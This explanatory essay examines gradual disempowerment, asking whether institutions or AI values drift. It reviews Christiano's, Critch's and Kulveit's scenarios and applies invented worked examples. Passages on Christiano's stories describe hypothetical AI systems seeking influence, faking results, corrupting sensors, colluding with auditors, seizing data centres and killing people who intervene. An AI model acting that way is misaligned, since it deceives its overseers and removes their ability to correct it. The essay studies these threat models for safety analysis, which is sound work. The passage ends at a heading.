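# Gradual disempowerment: do human institutions drift, or do AI values?

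## Two kinds of drift, and how to tell which one an argument needs

Gradual disempowerment is the claim that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, and perhaps permanently, as AI systems take over work and judgment that people used to supply. This could happen without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea under that name in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, and contrasted it with the abrupt takeovers that AI safety researchers usually discuss. They argue that markets, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they could not run without people, and that AI removes that dependence. Jedlička (2026), who criticizes such scenarios for leaving out conflict and resistance, describes the end point in *Why do we need social singularity?* as a "systemic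 drift" in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests.

Some versions of the argument require only that change in institutions. Others also require that AI systems which once served people well come to pursue something else, or that the systems were somewhat wrong from the start. The difference affects what would help. If institutions can drift while every AI system behaves as it did on its first day, keeping the systems' behaviour stable will not stop the drift.

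### AI values, and what counts as a change in them

To tell whether an AI system's values have changed, one needs a way to identify them. In *Values in the Wild*, a study by the AI company Anthropic of its own assistant, Claude, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) counted as a value any normative consideration that appeared to influence an answer to a subjective question. They judged this from the answers and made no claims about the model's inner nature. They extracted 3,307 distinct values from 308,210 conversations. Many appeared only in certain settings, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "human agency" in discussions of the ethics of technology. Someone who compared a set of relationship conversations with a set about technology ethics might conclude that Claude had changed, when only the questions had.

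So *AI values* should mean the goals and dispositions that an AI system acts on, as its behaviour across situations shows. A system can have values in this sense without wanting anything in the way a person does.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, define values more strictly, as a latent and stable preference structure that shows in a model's subjective judgments across contexts. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 language models and found that single answers varied between runs but stayed around a central point. Describing a stressful situation in the prompt shifted the scores, but the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) stayed the same, so the shift is best read as something the model was already disposed to do. Requiring stability is awkward here, though, because a preference that changed would never have counted as a value, and values could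 not drift by definition. The looser, behavioural definition avoids this.

*AI value drift* is a change over time in the values of the AI systems in use. The obvious cause is retraining, but an AI agent that keeps notes on its past work may also drift while its weights stay the same. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "goal drift" for behaviour that moves away from the original instructions because biases have built up in the agent's memory. *Agent Drift* (2026) likewise traces drift to the context an agent works from, since nobody had retrained the agents. *Value Drifts* (2025) uses "value drift" more narrowly, for changes in a model's stances (on climate change, for instance) during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Those changes happen before release, so they matter for disempowerment only if a company then deploys the altered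 model in place of an earlier one.

If each model keeps its values from release to retirement but the company's next model has different ones, the advice people get changes even though no single system has. This should count as a change on the AI side. Otherwise, one could explain away almost any drift in AI values by calling the retrained model a new model.

The rule matters only if successive models differ in their values, and the evidence suggests they do. Zhang and colleagues found that successive releases within one model family have different value profiles, and they call the model version "essential metadata" for any study of values. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) compares older and newer models at four companies on scales for faults such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The newer model scored lower, which is better, in 26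 of 30 comparisons. The reported p-value, 3 in 100,000, overstates the strength of this result because it treats the 30 comparisons as independent, although they come from only four pairs of models. The change was apparently an improvement, but the rule still counts it, because AI values can change for better or worse.

### Institutions, and the two meanings of "alignment"

*Institution* here means markets, firms, states and cultural systems, which produce outcomes that no single person chooses. Economists often use the word more narrowly. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) follows the economist Douglass North's 1990 definition of an institution as a constraint that people have devised, such as a law. The broader sense suits this subject better because a market or a culture can stop serving the people in it without anyone rewriting a rule.

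*Societal alignment* is the degree to which an institution produces what people want, and *institutional drift* is a fall in societal alignment over time. *AI alignment* is the degree to which an AI system does what a specified person or body wants. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. He points out that a system can perform almost perfectly and be fully transparent, yet still pursue one group's goals at the expense of another's.

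Recommender systems are the standard example. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) traces how a user's wish for connection becomes an engagement metric for the recommender, then a count of daily active users for the company, then quarterly revenue in the market. The recommender is well aligned with its operator, but the company and the market still do badly by a user who meant to talk to friends and spent the evening scrolling.

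Kulveit and colleagues use "aligned" for both AI systems and societal ones, so the reader has to check whether a sentence about "misaligned systems" concerns a chatbot or a tax office. They write about aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions, and they call today's societal systems "fairly aligned" because these broadly produce outcomes people prefer. Their first footnote says they don't mean that societal systems satisfy human preferences entirely, or that they are just or ethical. A reader's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, objects that this reduces the claim from fair alignment to some degree of alignment, and asks how anyone measured the degree, given that people may go along with a system simply because they cannot reject it. This is a good objection to any claim about how well institutions work today. It does less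 to weaken a claim about drift, which requires only that alignment is declining, though people whose institutions never served them have less to lose.

People keep institutions aligned through two kinds of control. *Explicit control* is deliberate steering, such as voting or choosing what to buy. *Implicit control* comes from institutions' need for human labour and cooperation. For example, a government that alienates its soldiers and tax collectors soon has trouble governing, whatever powers its constitution gives it. If most people lose control while a few keep or gain it, the result is *power concentration*, which is different from the disempowerment of everyone, including owners and rulers.

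AI alignment can fall without any AI value drift, because human values can change while AI values stay fixed. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, notes that social norms change over decades and that AI systems may help to change them, so a system with fixed values can become less aligned. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates such a case. Assistants that anchored users to their historical values slowed the users' adjustment to a changing environment, and institutions that followed the users' consensus also adjusted more slowly. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) raises the concern that governing systems in 2050 might still optimise for the values of 2026.

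### Three possibilities and two tests

An argument for gradual disempowerment can therefore rest on any of three possibilities:

- Institutions drift while AI values stay fixed and adequate.
- AI values are fixed but flawed. They never change, but they were somewhat wrong at deployment, and institutions spread the flaw into more and more decisions.
- AI values themselves change, through retraining, memory, feedback or replacement by a successor.

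The locked-in systems of 2050 closely resemble the fixed but flawed ones. Their fault appears only after deployment, but the AI does not have to change for it to appear.

In all of these cases institutions may serve people worse, so we can't identify the cause from the damage alone. Großmann makes a similar point about single systems: an aligned system may cause harm by accident, or through effects outside the model, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. One has to check which parts of the argument its conclusion depends on.

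Two thought experiments help show which kind of drift an argument needs. Neither has a standard name, so we will call them the fixed-AI test and the fixed-institution test. In the *fixed-AI test*, we check whether an argument still works if no AI system's values ever change. Only the values are fixed. AI systems may still become cheaper and more capable and spread into new jobs, and companies may still release new models with the same values as the old ones. In the *fixed-institution test*, we check whether the argument still works if institutions' incentives and their need for people never change, however much AI values change.

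### An invented example

Every number in this example is an invention, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. It covers ten years in one country.

(a) Suppose a state's revenue is 1,000, of which 800 comes from taxes on wages. Ten years later its revenue is 2,000, of which 200 comes from taxes on wages and the rest from taxes on firms that run on AI. Citizens can withhold the wage taxes by refusing to work, but they can do nothing about the rest. The share of revenue they can withhold has fallen from 80% to 10%, even though every AI system has done what its operator asked.

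(b) People in the same country consult an AI adviser about their plans. Its training left it too inclined to agree, so from the day of its release it misses 40% of the problems in the plans it handles. The adviser never changes, but the share of plans it handles rises from 10% to 90%. If people miss no problems in the plans they handle themselves, and problems are spread evenly across plans, the share of all problems that go unnoticed rises from 4% (10% × 40%) to 36% (90% × 40%).

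(c) The adviser handles half of all decisions throughout. At first it misses 10% of the problems. The company regularly retrains it on users' approval, as it always has. Users approve of agreeable advice, so after ten years the adviser misses 40%. With the same simplification about people, the share of all problems missed rises from 5% to 20%.

Each test freezes one side and lets the other run. The table gives the result after ten years.

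| Case | Start | Ten years later | With AI values frozen | With institutions frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Revenue that citizens could withhold | 80% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| (b) Missed problems, flawed adviser | 4% | 36% | 36% | 4% |
| (c) Missed problems, retrained adviser | 5% | 20% | 5% | 20% |

The revenue case passes the fixed-AI test and fails the fixed-institution test, because the only thing that changes is how much the state needs its workers. The retrained adviser case gets the opposite results, because the adviser changed while the company's incentive to please its users stayed the same.

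The fixed-AI test gives the same results for the flawed adviser as for the revenue case, so it cannot distinguish an argument that works with good AI values from one that needs the AI to have a constant flaw. Making that distinction requires also asking whether the AI values could have been right from the start. An adviser with a miss rate of zero would do no harm at any share of decisions, whereas the revenue case has no error rate to correct.

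The revenue case also has a gap. A fall from 80% to 10% shows that citizens have lost leverage, but not that the state treats them worse, and they can still vote. To conclude that the state will neglect its citizens, an argument also needs the premise that states look after people largely because they depend on them, and that explicit control will not compensate for the lost leverage.

The assumption that people miss nothing affects the increase in missed problems for the flawed adviser, but not for the retrained one. If people miss 20% of the problems in the decisions they handle themselves, the flawed adviser raises the total missed from 22% to 38%, a rise of 16 points instead of the 32 in the simplified version. If people missed 40%, as the adviser does, handing decisions over would make no difference, and if they missed more, it would help. With the retrained adviser, the total rises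 by 15 points whatever people miss, because they handle the same half of the decisions before and after.

Real arguments may well combine the two kinds of drift. Suppose an adviser's share of decisions grows from 10% to 90% while retraining raises its miss rate from 10% to 40%, and the people who make the remaining decisions miss nothing. Missed problems then rise from 1% to 36% of decisions. They would reach only 9% if the adviser's values stayed fixed, and only 4% if its share of decisions did. Wider use alone therefore adds 8 points, and retraining alone adds 3. The other 24 points appear only when both happen, so it would be a mistake to credit them to either one.

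## Christiano's and Critch's stories of slow failure, 2019 to 2021

Several years before Kulveit and colleagues named gradual disempowerment, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch published blog posts with stories in which people lose control of society although no single AI system sets out to seize it. Such stories can show at most that a path is conceivable, and Christiano himself wrote that any precise picture of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely. The stories are still useful because the two men then argued in public about what had gone wrong in them. Christiano thought the AI systems must have been failing their owners, while Critch thought competition between firms could do the damage even if each system served its owner fairly well.

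### Getting what people can measure

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping him work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. A campaigner can learn to persuade Bob by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. Helping him judge Alice is harder, because nobody can score the result soon enough to learn by trial and error. Machine learning widens the gap, since it can search a huge number of strategies for whichever scores best. The same contrast holds between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, or between raising someone's wealth on paper and increasing their control over resources.

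People respond by choosing proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about, but over time the proxies stop tracking what they stand for. Companies pursue profit, eventually mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints, in the end by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money has changed something in the world.

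For a while people notice these problems and improve the proxies. Then the system becomes too complicated for people to repair by reasoning, so the repairs also come to depend on trial and error towards some measurable goal. Christiano doesn't expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a time, and a state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. He grants that there will be a legitimate argument about whether the purposes of the AI systems are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

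The AI systems in this story pursue proxies that people gave them in training, and the only later change to the proxies that Christiano describes is that people improve them. These systems need not be simple tools. One reader titled a comment on the story *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*. The change in society is that human reasoning, which now does much to steer it, loses influence to optimisation by trial and error.

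The story therefore passes the fixed-AI test. If the systems' goals never changed, people would lose the repairs that slow the decline, but the rest of the story would still happen. The story does require the goals to be wrong. Christiano presents the post's problems as the most important ones if people fail to solve intent alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its operator wants. An adviser that helped Bob think, instead of persuading him, would break the chain of events. The story is a case of fixed but flawed AI values, like the invented adviser that was too agreeable from the start.

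The fixed-institution test gives a less clear result. Christiano's story does not need incentives to change, because he says that existing institutions already favour goals that are easy to measure. It does need institutions to rely less on people. If companies, ministries and police forces still needed human judgment as much as they do now, human reasoning would keep much of its influence. More capable systems could still manipulate customers even if everyone had a job, and Christiano does not separate that harm from the harm of people losing their role. But his ending, in which people have no real ability left to influence where society goes, seems to require that they lose that role.

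### Patterns that seek influence

The post then discusses AI systems that try to expand their own influence, as a corrupt bureaucrat or a company obsessed with growth does. Christiano describes training as trying out vast numbers of policies (ways of choosing what to do) and keeping those that score well. Once a policy that seeks influence models the world well enough, it will score well too, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Trainers then cannot use the score to tell it apart from a policy that simply does the job.

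Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce an influence-seeking policy. He worries because many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. He is partly reassured that training modifies successful policies little by little, so a system might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it was sophisticated enough to gain anything by pretending. But a system with an imperfect grasp of its goal could raise its score as easily by becoming slightly more influence-seeking as by understanding the goal better. He thinks it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to prevent it. These are his judgments from 2019, and he offers no experiments to support them.

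Such systems would behave well at first. They would earn money for their owners and give sensible policy advice, so people would consult them more. Occasionally one would fail conspicuously, as when an automated company took the money and disappeared. If people handled the small failures well, they might never see a medium-sized one that alarmed them. Tests would help only while the testers could outthink the systems, and a test of how nice a system seemed would favor those best at giving that impression.

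Meanwhile, firms, police forces and armies automate until society could not recover if many automated systems failed together. After that, the influence-seeking systems have more to gain from a breakdown than from continued good behaviour. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could then set off a cascade of failures. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order that is not carried out.

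In Christiano's account, the AI systems acquire their influence-seeking disposition in training and only their circumstances change later, though an observer who saw helpful systems turn hostile might well call this value drift. So this story also passes the fixed-AI test, again only with flawed values. It fails the fixed-institution test because, in a society that still needed people in its offices, factories and barracks, influence-seeking systems could cause serious local failures, but people could recover from them.

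However, Christiano also says that his concern does not depend on the details of machine learning. He says it would apply to an economy in which engineers try to design better automated companies by trial and error, because patterns that expand their own influence would tend to become dominant there too. If this happens after release, and influence-seeking systems crowd out the others, the mix of AI values in use changes. That counts as AI value drift even if each system keeps the values it started with. Dan Hendrycks later built a separate argument on this kind of natural selection. Christiano does not say how much of the selection takes place in training and how much afterwards, so this version of his story may or may not require AI values to drift.

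### The production web

Two years later, Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, turned to the trade between firms that use AI. "Multipolar" means that many companies or states hold powerful AI, as opposed to one dominant power. The main story, the production web, goes like this:

1. Technology companies sell management assistants, software that studies a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them.
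2. Firms that leave these decisions to people fall behind, so companies in nearly every industry automate their management.
3. The most automated firms negotiate fastest, and a small economy grows up among them. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can keep going without input from any firm outside the group.
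4. One of these firms develops an engineering assistant, which can also upgrade the management software. Within a few years software and robots replace all the human workers at most of the firms, and the workers leave with generous payments.
5. Human-run banks are too slow for the firms, which switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are cheap and plentiful, and antitrust law judges harm by the welfare of consumers, so nobody can make a case in court.
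6. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the firms, whose facilities are well defended. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

Critch then varies the story. In one variation, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries either loosen theirs or lose importance. In a fast variation, autonomous organisations trade in a new digital currency and are covering the Earth with self-copying factories early in the second year.

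All the versions end the same way, and Critch calls a process of this sort a *robust agent-agnostic process*. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if someone wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it makes little difference who walks in front. In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process on course by favouring whoever automates next, so Critch doubts that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company would be enough to stop it.

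The agreement between the versions is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Critch wrote them all from the same assumptions. In each, the automated firms outcompete the others and no government or group of firms stops them. One reader who admired the post doubted its assumption of efficiency, because large organisations can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against automated firms.

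Critch doesn't dismiss the role of AI values. He says the disaster can be explained by the behaviour of many agents, none of them mainly responsible, or by the competitive pressure on all of them. The remedy for the first is to give every agent strong preferences against pushing people aside. The remedy for the second is to reduce the pressure and set up more cooperative ways of doing business. He considers both remedies valuable and "arguably necessary".

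In his story, the firms' objectives could loosely be described as maximising production, but they are really large, opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices in the early days of the software. The AI values therefore date from training, near the start of the story, and are not quite what anybody would have chosen.

### The version of 2023

Critch and Russell (2023) retold the production web story in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of risks from AI to whole societies. They put it under "diffusion of responsibility", which covers harm from technology for which no unified group is mainly accountable. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage, but in the production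 web story they either can't or can do so only with terrible consequences. The best outcome is a shutdown followed by decades of economic dislocation.

Critch and Russell summarise the mechanism in four steps. AI spread while it was helping its users. Competition then led institutions to hand over control, because automation made them faster and because automated firms preferred to deal with other automated firms. People could not agree on when or how far to slow down. Once the loop had closed, neither production nor consumption gave the firms an incentive to protect human well-being. This is institutional drift through the loss of implicit control, since the firms had treated people well while they needed workers and customers.

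In the 2023 version, each firm pursues a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status instead of production. Its software learned these objectives by imitating human business leaders. The software could faithfully copy executives who behaved tolerably when they needed staff and customers, and become harmful only when firms no longer needed either. The harm would then come from a change in circumstances while the AI's values stayed the same, as with the systems that still optimise in 2050 for the values of 2026.

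We can't tell from the heading whether AI values were at fault. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the scheme as based on whether anyone intended harm, and every system in the story could pursue the wrong thing without anyone intending harm.

### Christiano's version of the same future

Critch's post reminded Christiano to publish a story he had written some months before and considered similar in many ways. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) imagines a world where alignment is harder, and society more competent, than he expects. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that matches what people want. Christiano assumes that AI systems learn exactly what their training rewards, which is making things look good to the people who judge the results.

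At first people can follow what the systems do. Later they can't tell whether a factory design is good or why one robot is better than another, so they judge by results. In some early accidents, a financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report earnings that don't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the enemy corrupts the communications so that everything appears to be fine.

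People fix these problems by changing the rewards. Developers impose a large penalty if a fraud comes to light later, and they add satellites and other sensors so that a single corrupted channel can't hide a disaster. The systems learn to plan further ahead and make sure nothing looks suspicious next year either. Results improve, and people hand over more to the systems. By now they couldn't stop without accepting military irrelevance, unless China stopped as well.

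For a time people also train watchdogs, AI systems meant to explain what people should be afraid of, and the warnings lead to real improvements. But a watchdog trained to produce frightening accounts can always produce one. As the world becomes harder to understand, people can no longer tell the real warnings from the bogus ones, and they stop reacting. Eventually machines disable the sensors, seize the data centres, replace the incoming data with images of good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

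A reader asked why no AI inspector would earn a reward by exposing the plot. Christiano replied that the plot would have to be one that people could not recognise as bad even after someone pointed out all the catches. He called this one of the main ways the story was more pessimistic than his own expectations.

When Critch asked which machines in the story were misaligned, Christiano said all of them. Each looks for plans that people will approve of in hindsight, and finds them. He stressed that the failure did not come from helpful machines interacting badly. Aligned watchdogs, he said, would have explained the risks to people, including how someone might corrupt the sensors.

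The AIs' values in this story change after deployment, because developers keep amending the rewards, but the flaw stays the same. This makes the fixed-AI test hard to apply. If we freeze the systems after the repairs, the story runs to its end, but if we freeze them before, the frauds stay visible and people would probably trust the systems with less. Christiano mentions similar stories in which fraud and theft bring down civilisation much earlier, but he doesn't work one out. So the post leaves open whether the disaster requires retraining or whether retraining only makes it more orderly. The fixed-institution test is easier to apply. If factories and armies still needed people who understood them, those people could tell whether a factory was making widgets or weapons without asking a machine, and the deception would fail.

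### Would aligned AI managers have warned their boards?

In comments on Critch's post, Christiano and another alignment researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, objected that the AI systems in the production web were failing their own users and owners, which would make the scenario an ordinary alignment failure spread over many firms. Tom Davidson debated the same question with Kulveit and colleagues in 2025.

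Christiano went through the story looking for the step at which shareholders lose out. A firm whose AI served its shareholders would also automate completely, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as possible, so none of these steps explains the harm. Competition can force firms to produce and invest a great deal, but it doesn't settle who gets the proceeds in the end. He asked why an aligned AI chief executive would not discuss the situation openly with the board. He also asked why, if food and oxygen were running out while factories still got their electricity, systems that served people would not put the same effort into supplying them.

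Critch answered by describing how a company's board gives up control to an AI chief executive. At first the board meets with the AI regularly and corrects its course. The directors come to see these meetings as slow and bureaucratic, and they fear that their company is becoming uncompetitive, so they tell the AI to act without them more often. Even if it warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less well, they tell it to go ahead. Every board would like the others to stop, but no one manages to strike a deal.

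Critch accepts that an aligned system might well warn its owners, but he thinks the warning would not stop the process, because a company whose board was the only one to heed it would lose to its competitors. Another reader asked why the AI executives, many of whom would have reached the same conclusion, would not arrange a joint slowdown. Critch replied that serving a board well does not make a system good at bargaining with other companies, and he pointed to antitrust law as an obstacle to such deals.

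Some of the disagreement was about the word "aligned". Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and warned against rounding a number close to 1 up to 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That calculation applies only if small errors compound and nobody corrects them, which is the point in dispute. Christiano was willing to speak of degrees, but he did not regard Critch's chief executive as a borderline case. He called it textbook misalignment when a system keeps its owners content with each decision while moving further and further from what they want.

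They also disagreed about the cost of keeping human values in a competitive economy, which Christiano thought was tiny. He estimated that if one person saves 95% of their income while everyone else saves 99%, that person's share of the world falls by about half as the economy grows 10,000-fold. In the simplest model, where wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, the loss is nearer a third, which supports his view. Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people was small, but thought that ignoring human values could give a larger advantage early on.

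His example was two cultures, A and B, which both want to preserve human values. Inside A, a subculture forms that cares more about efficiency, and it makes A richer and faster. By the time B feels threatened, A's leaders no longer have the power to suppress the subculture, so B allows one of its own. Each step is too small to make the leaders negotiate. The two subcultures then cooperate with each other more easily than the original cultures did, because growth is simpler to agree on than human flourishing.

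Christiano asked for a concrete case of that cooperation. He said American manufacturers who shared their methods freely with Chinese ones would lose money, so competition would eliminate them. Critch suggested that two monopolies might charge each other lower prices if both gained by it. Mutual gain explains why firms make deals, but not why production-minded firms would make better deals with one another than other firms do. The thread ended without an answer, and Critch said he would try to sort out the confusions in a new post.

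Carl Shulman, who also writes on AI risk, argued that governments could intervene. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of more than $40 trillion and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of about $130 trillion. These powers already regulate companies for reasons far less serious than extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn them of the danger, and there are few enough powers to make a deal feasible. Shulman concluded that good alignment between each AI system and its own user basically blocks Critch's scenarios, but he thought the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking huge risks.

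Critch put the chance that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a world takeover by a single power at most at about 3%. He gave no derivation for either number. Shulman's argument also depends on the advisers being competent, not just honest. One reader described a scenario in which well-meaning military systems that are bad at bargaining sincerely recommend hair-trigger threats that lead to war. Shulman thought systems with that much responsibility would be able to forecast the risk.

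### What the production web needs from its AI systems

Critch's production web fails the fixed-institution test because the harm begins when firms stop needing human workers, customers and banks. If firms kept needing them, the harm would not begin.

Critch's original story passes the fixed-AI test because developers trained the firms' objectives early on and no later step depends on those objectives changing. The engineering assistant upgrades the management software, and Critch doesn't say whether this alters the software's objectives, but the rest of the story works either way. The flaw in the objectives matters more, and Critch states it outright at the point in the story where people realise what the firms have been pursuing.

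His account of the boards is harder to classify. An AI chief executive with constant values could make worse decisions simply because nobody corrects it any more, and that case would pass the test. But Critch also describes a gradual decline in how well the machines are aligned with human values, which could mean that the machines themselves change, though he does not say whether he means this.

Rohin Shah, who summarised both 2021 stories for a newsletter on alignment research, thought that each combined a failure of alignment with a failure of coordination, and that neither story would be very plausible if people fixed either failure. Critch agreed. This is a significant concession, because it means that even in his view the production web depends on AI systems that serve people imperfectly.

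The two-cultures example comes closest to avoiding that flaw. In it, Critch says that the technology is aligned with the members of the efficiency-minded subculture, and that these people are the ones who don't care enough about preserving humanity. Up to that point, this is a story of power concentration driven by a change in human institutions, and it passes the fixed-AI test with AI systems that do what their owners want. But the members of the subculture eventually lose control too, "perhaps willfully, or perhaps carelessly", and Critch does not explain how they would lose it carelessly if their systems kept serving them.

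## Kulveit and colleagues on the economy and the state: institutions change, AI goals need not

Critch's production web depended on management software that had learned somewhat wrong objectives. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the longer version of their conference paper, describe a similar decline in which each AI system may do just what its operator asks. Their argument has six claims:

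1. Large societal systems, such as governments and economies, respond to what people do and broadly produce outcomes that people prefer. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line through both explicit and implicit control. Implicit control is easy to overlook, since nobody has seen a society without it.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of control weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
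4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse. For example, a rich industry can influence the rules that apply to it.
6. If several systems go wrong together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

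They call this outcome an existential catastrophe because humanity would permanently lose its potential. They argue from mechanisms and historical parallels, and don't claim to have measured a decline already under way. They apply the argument to the economy, culture and the state. Culture is a harder case because the behaviour of the AI systems may change there as well.

### How people could lose their hold on the economy

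Most people can buy things because they can sell their work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and that about 60% of GDP goes to labour, a share they call remarkably stable for over a century. In their example, farmers, shippers and baristas supply a cup of coffee mostly for the money, and the customer can buy it because someone pays for the customer's work too. If AI did the work, the money now spent on wages would by default go elsewhere, and firms would lose much of their reason to make what workers want.

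The two figures describe how much the economy depends on people today. They are not evidence that this dependence is declining, and they don't measure how much consumers depend on wages. Since consumer spending is larger than the labour share, at least a seventh of that spending must come from other sources, such as dividends, pensions and benefits. People would have to live on those sources if wages disappeared.

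Earlier machines left people with other work to do. A calculator took over arithmetic, but people still had to decide which sums were worth doing. AI systems increasingly do both. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the risk with a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first and then collapse before machines take over the last task, so rising wages would not show that workers were safe. This result assumes that machines eventually do every task. In another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, machines never take over some tasks, and wages fall sharply but later recover.

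People can lose their role without anyone wanting it. As in Critch's production web, firms that leave decisions to people lose ground to firms that let software decide. AI is also cheaper to add, because a skilled worker needs years of training, while another copy of an AI system needs only computing power. Regulation widens the cost gap, since an employer owes human staff a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, and owes an AI system nothing comparable.

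Human skills may decline before AI is ready to replace them, a process that Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. If everyone expects AI to take over translation, for instance, students choose other courses and employers stop training beginners. Ten years later, customers turn to AI partly because there are fewer good translators. This could happen even if the original forecast overrated the AI.

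People would also lose their deliberate ways of steering the economy. A strike has little force if the employer can operate without the strikers, and an industry that many people refuse to work for could use AI instead. Boycotts would hurt less if households did less of the spending.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people are richer than before and growth figures look excellent, but the economy responds to people less and less. To illustrate with invented numbers, if output grew from 100 to 2,000 while the share going to wages fell from 60% to 6%, total wages would double from 60 to 120, but workers' share of the economy would be a tenth of what it was. If AI-run firms then bid up the price of land and energy fivefold, wages of 120 would buy only as much land and energy as 24 used to. If this went far enough, the result would be *absolute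 disempowerment*, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, even though cheap entertainment might still be plentiful.

### What the state needs its citizens for

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about governments. They draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Dictators also depend on people, for example to staff the secret police.

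Taxation is the simplest of the three points of dependence they examine. A government funded by taxes on its people's work gains when those people are healthy, educated and productive. If AI produces most of the output, the government gains more from looking after AI companies than its people.

Security forces limit a government in two ways. If a government harms the communities its soldiers come from, the soldiers may stage a coup or stand aside while others overthrow it. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Automated police and weapons would weaken both limits. Better surveillance might also let the government stop protests before they grew, and citizens would then lose revolution as a last resort.

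Law also depends on people, because officials and judges interpret it with some discretion. If AI systems drafted statutes and decided cases, citizens might need an AI system to understand the law.

Governments have reasons to automate anyway. They fear falling behind other states in defence and economic planning, and machines can process information around the clock. Governments may also want officials who obey. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, "if successfully controlled", do not take bribes, build independent power bases or challenge authority out of conviction. In this case, AI that is better aligned with the government makes the government more dangerous to its citizens. The mechanism does not require AI goals to change, and it works best when the AI stays loyal.

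The result might look good for a long time. Crime and petty corruption could fall, services could improve, and elections could continue while ministers asked AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. In the worse version, the state would pursue its own survival and treat people as a risk to manage.

Kulveit and colleagues cite *rentier states* as a precedent. These are countries whose governments rely largely on income such as oil revenue. The governments need little tax from their citizens, who become less involved in politics, and they can use the revenue to keep elites and the army loyal. Oil has no goals, so their neglect of their people cannot come from a change in the goals of whatever replaced the taxpayers. The precedent therefore supports a version of the argument that does not require AI values to drift.

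The history of rentier states is more mixed than the comparison suggests. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a position paper that applies the same reasoning to AI, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states where most citizens live in abject poverty. This is hard to reconcile with Oman's record, since child mortality there fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle East average was 32. Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head, but its infant mortality was 109 per thousand in 2010. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, think autocrats share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, used its revenue to build a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

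Other pressures may stop a government from neglecting taxpayers it no longer depends on, but AI could weaken some of those pressures too. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about surveillance, rulers would have less reason to fear a revolt, and Oman's citizens would lose the protection that Eibl and Hertog think they had.

### Why one institution may not correct another

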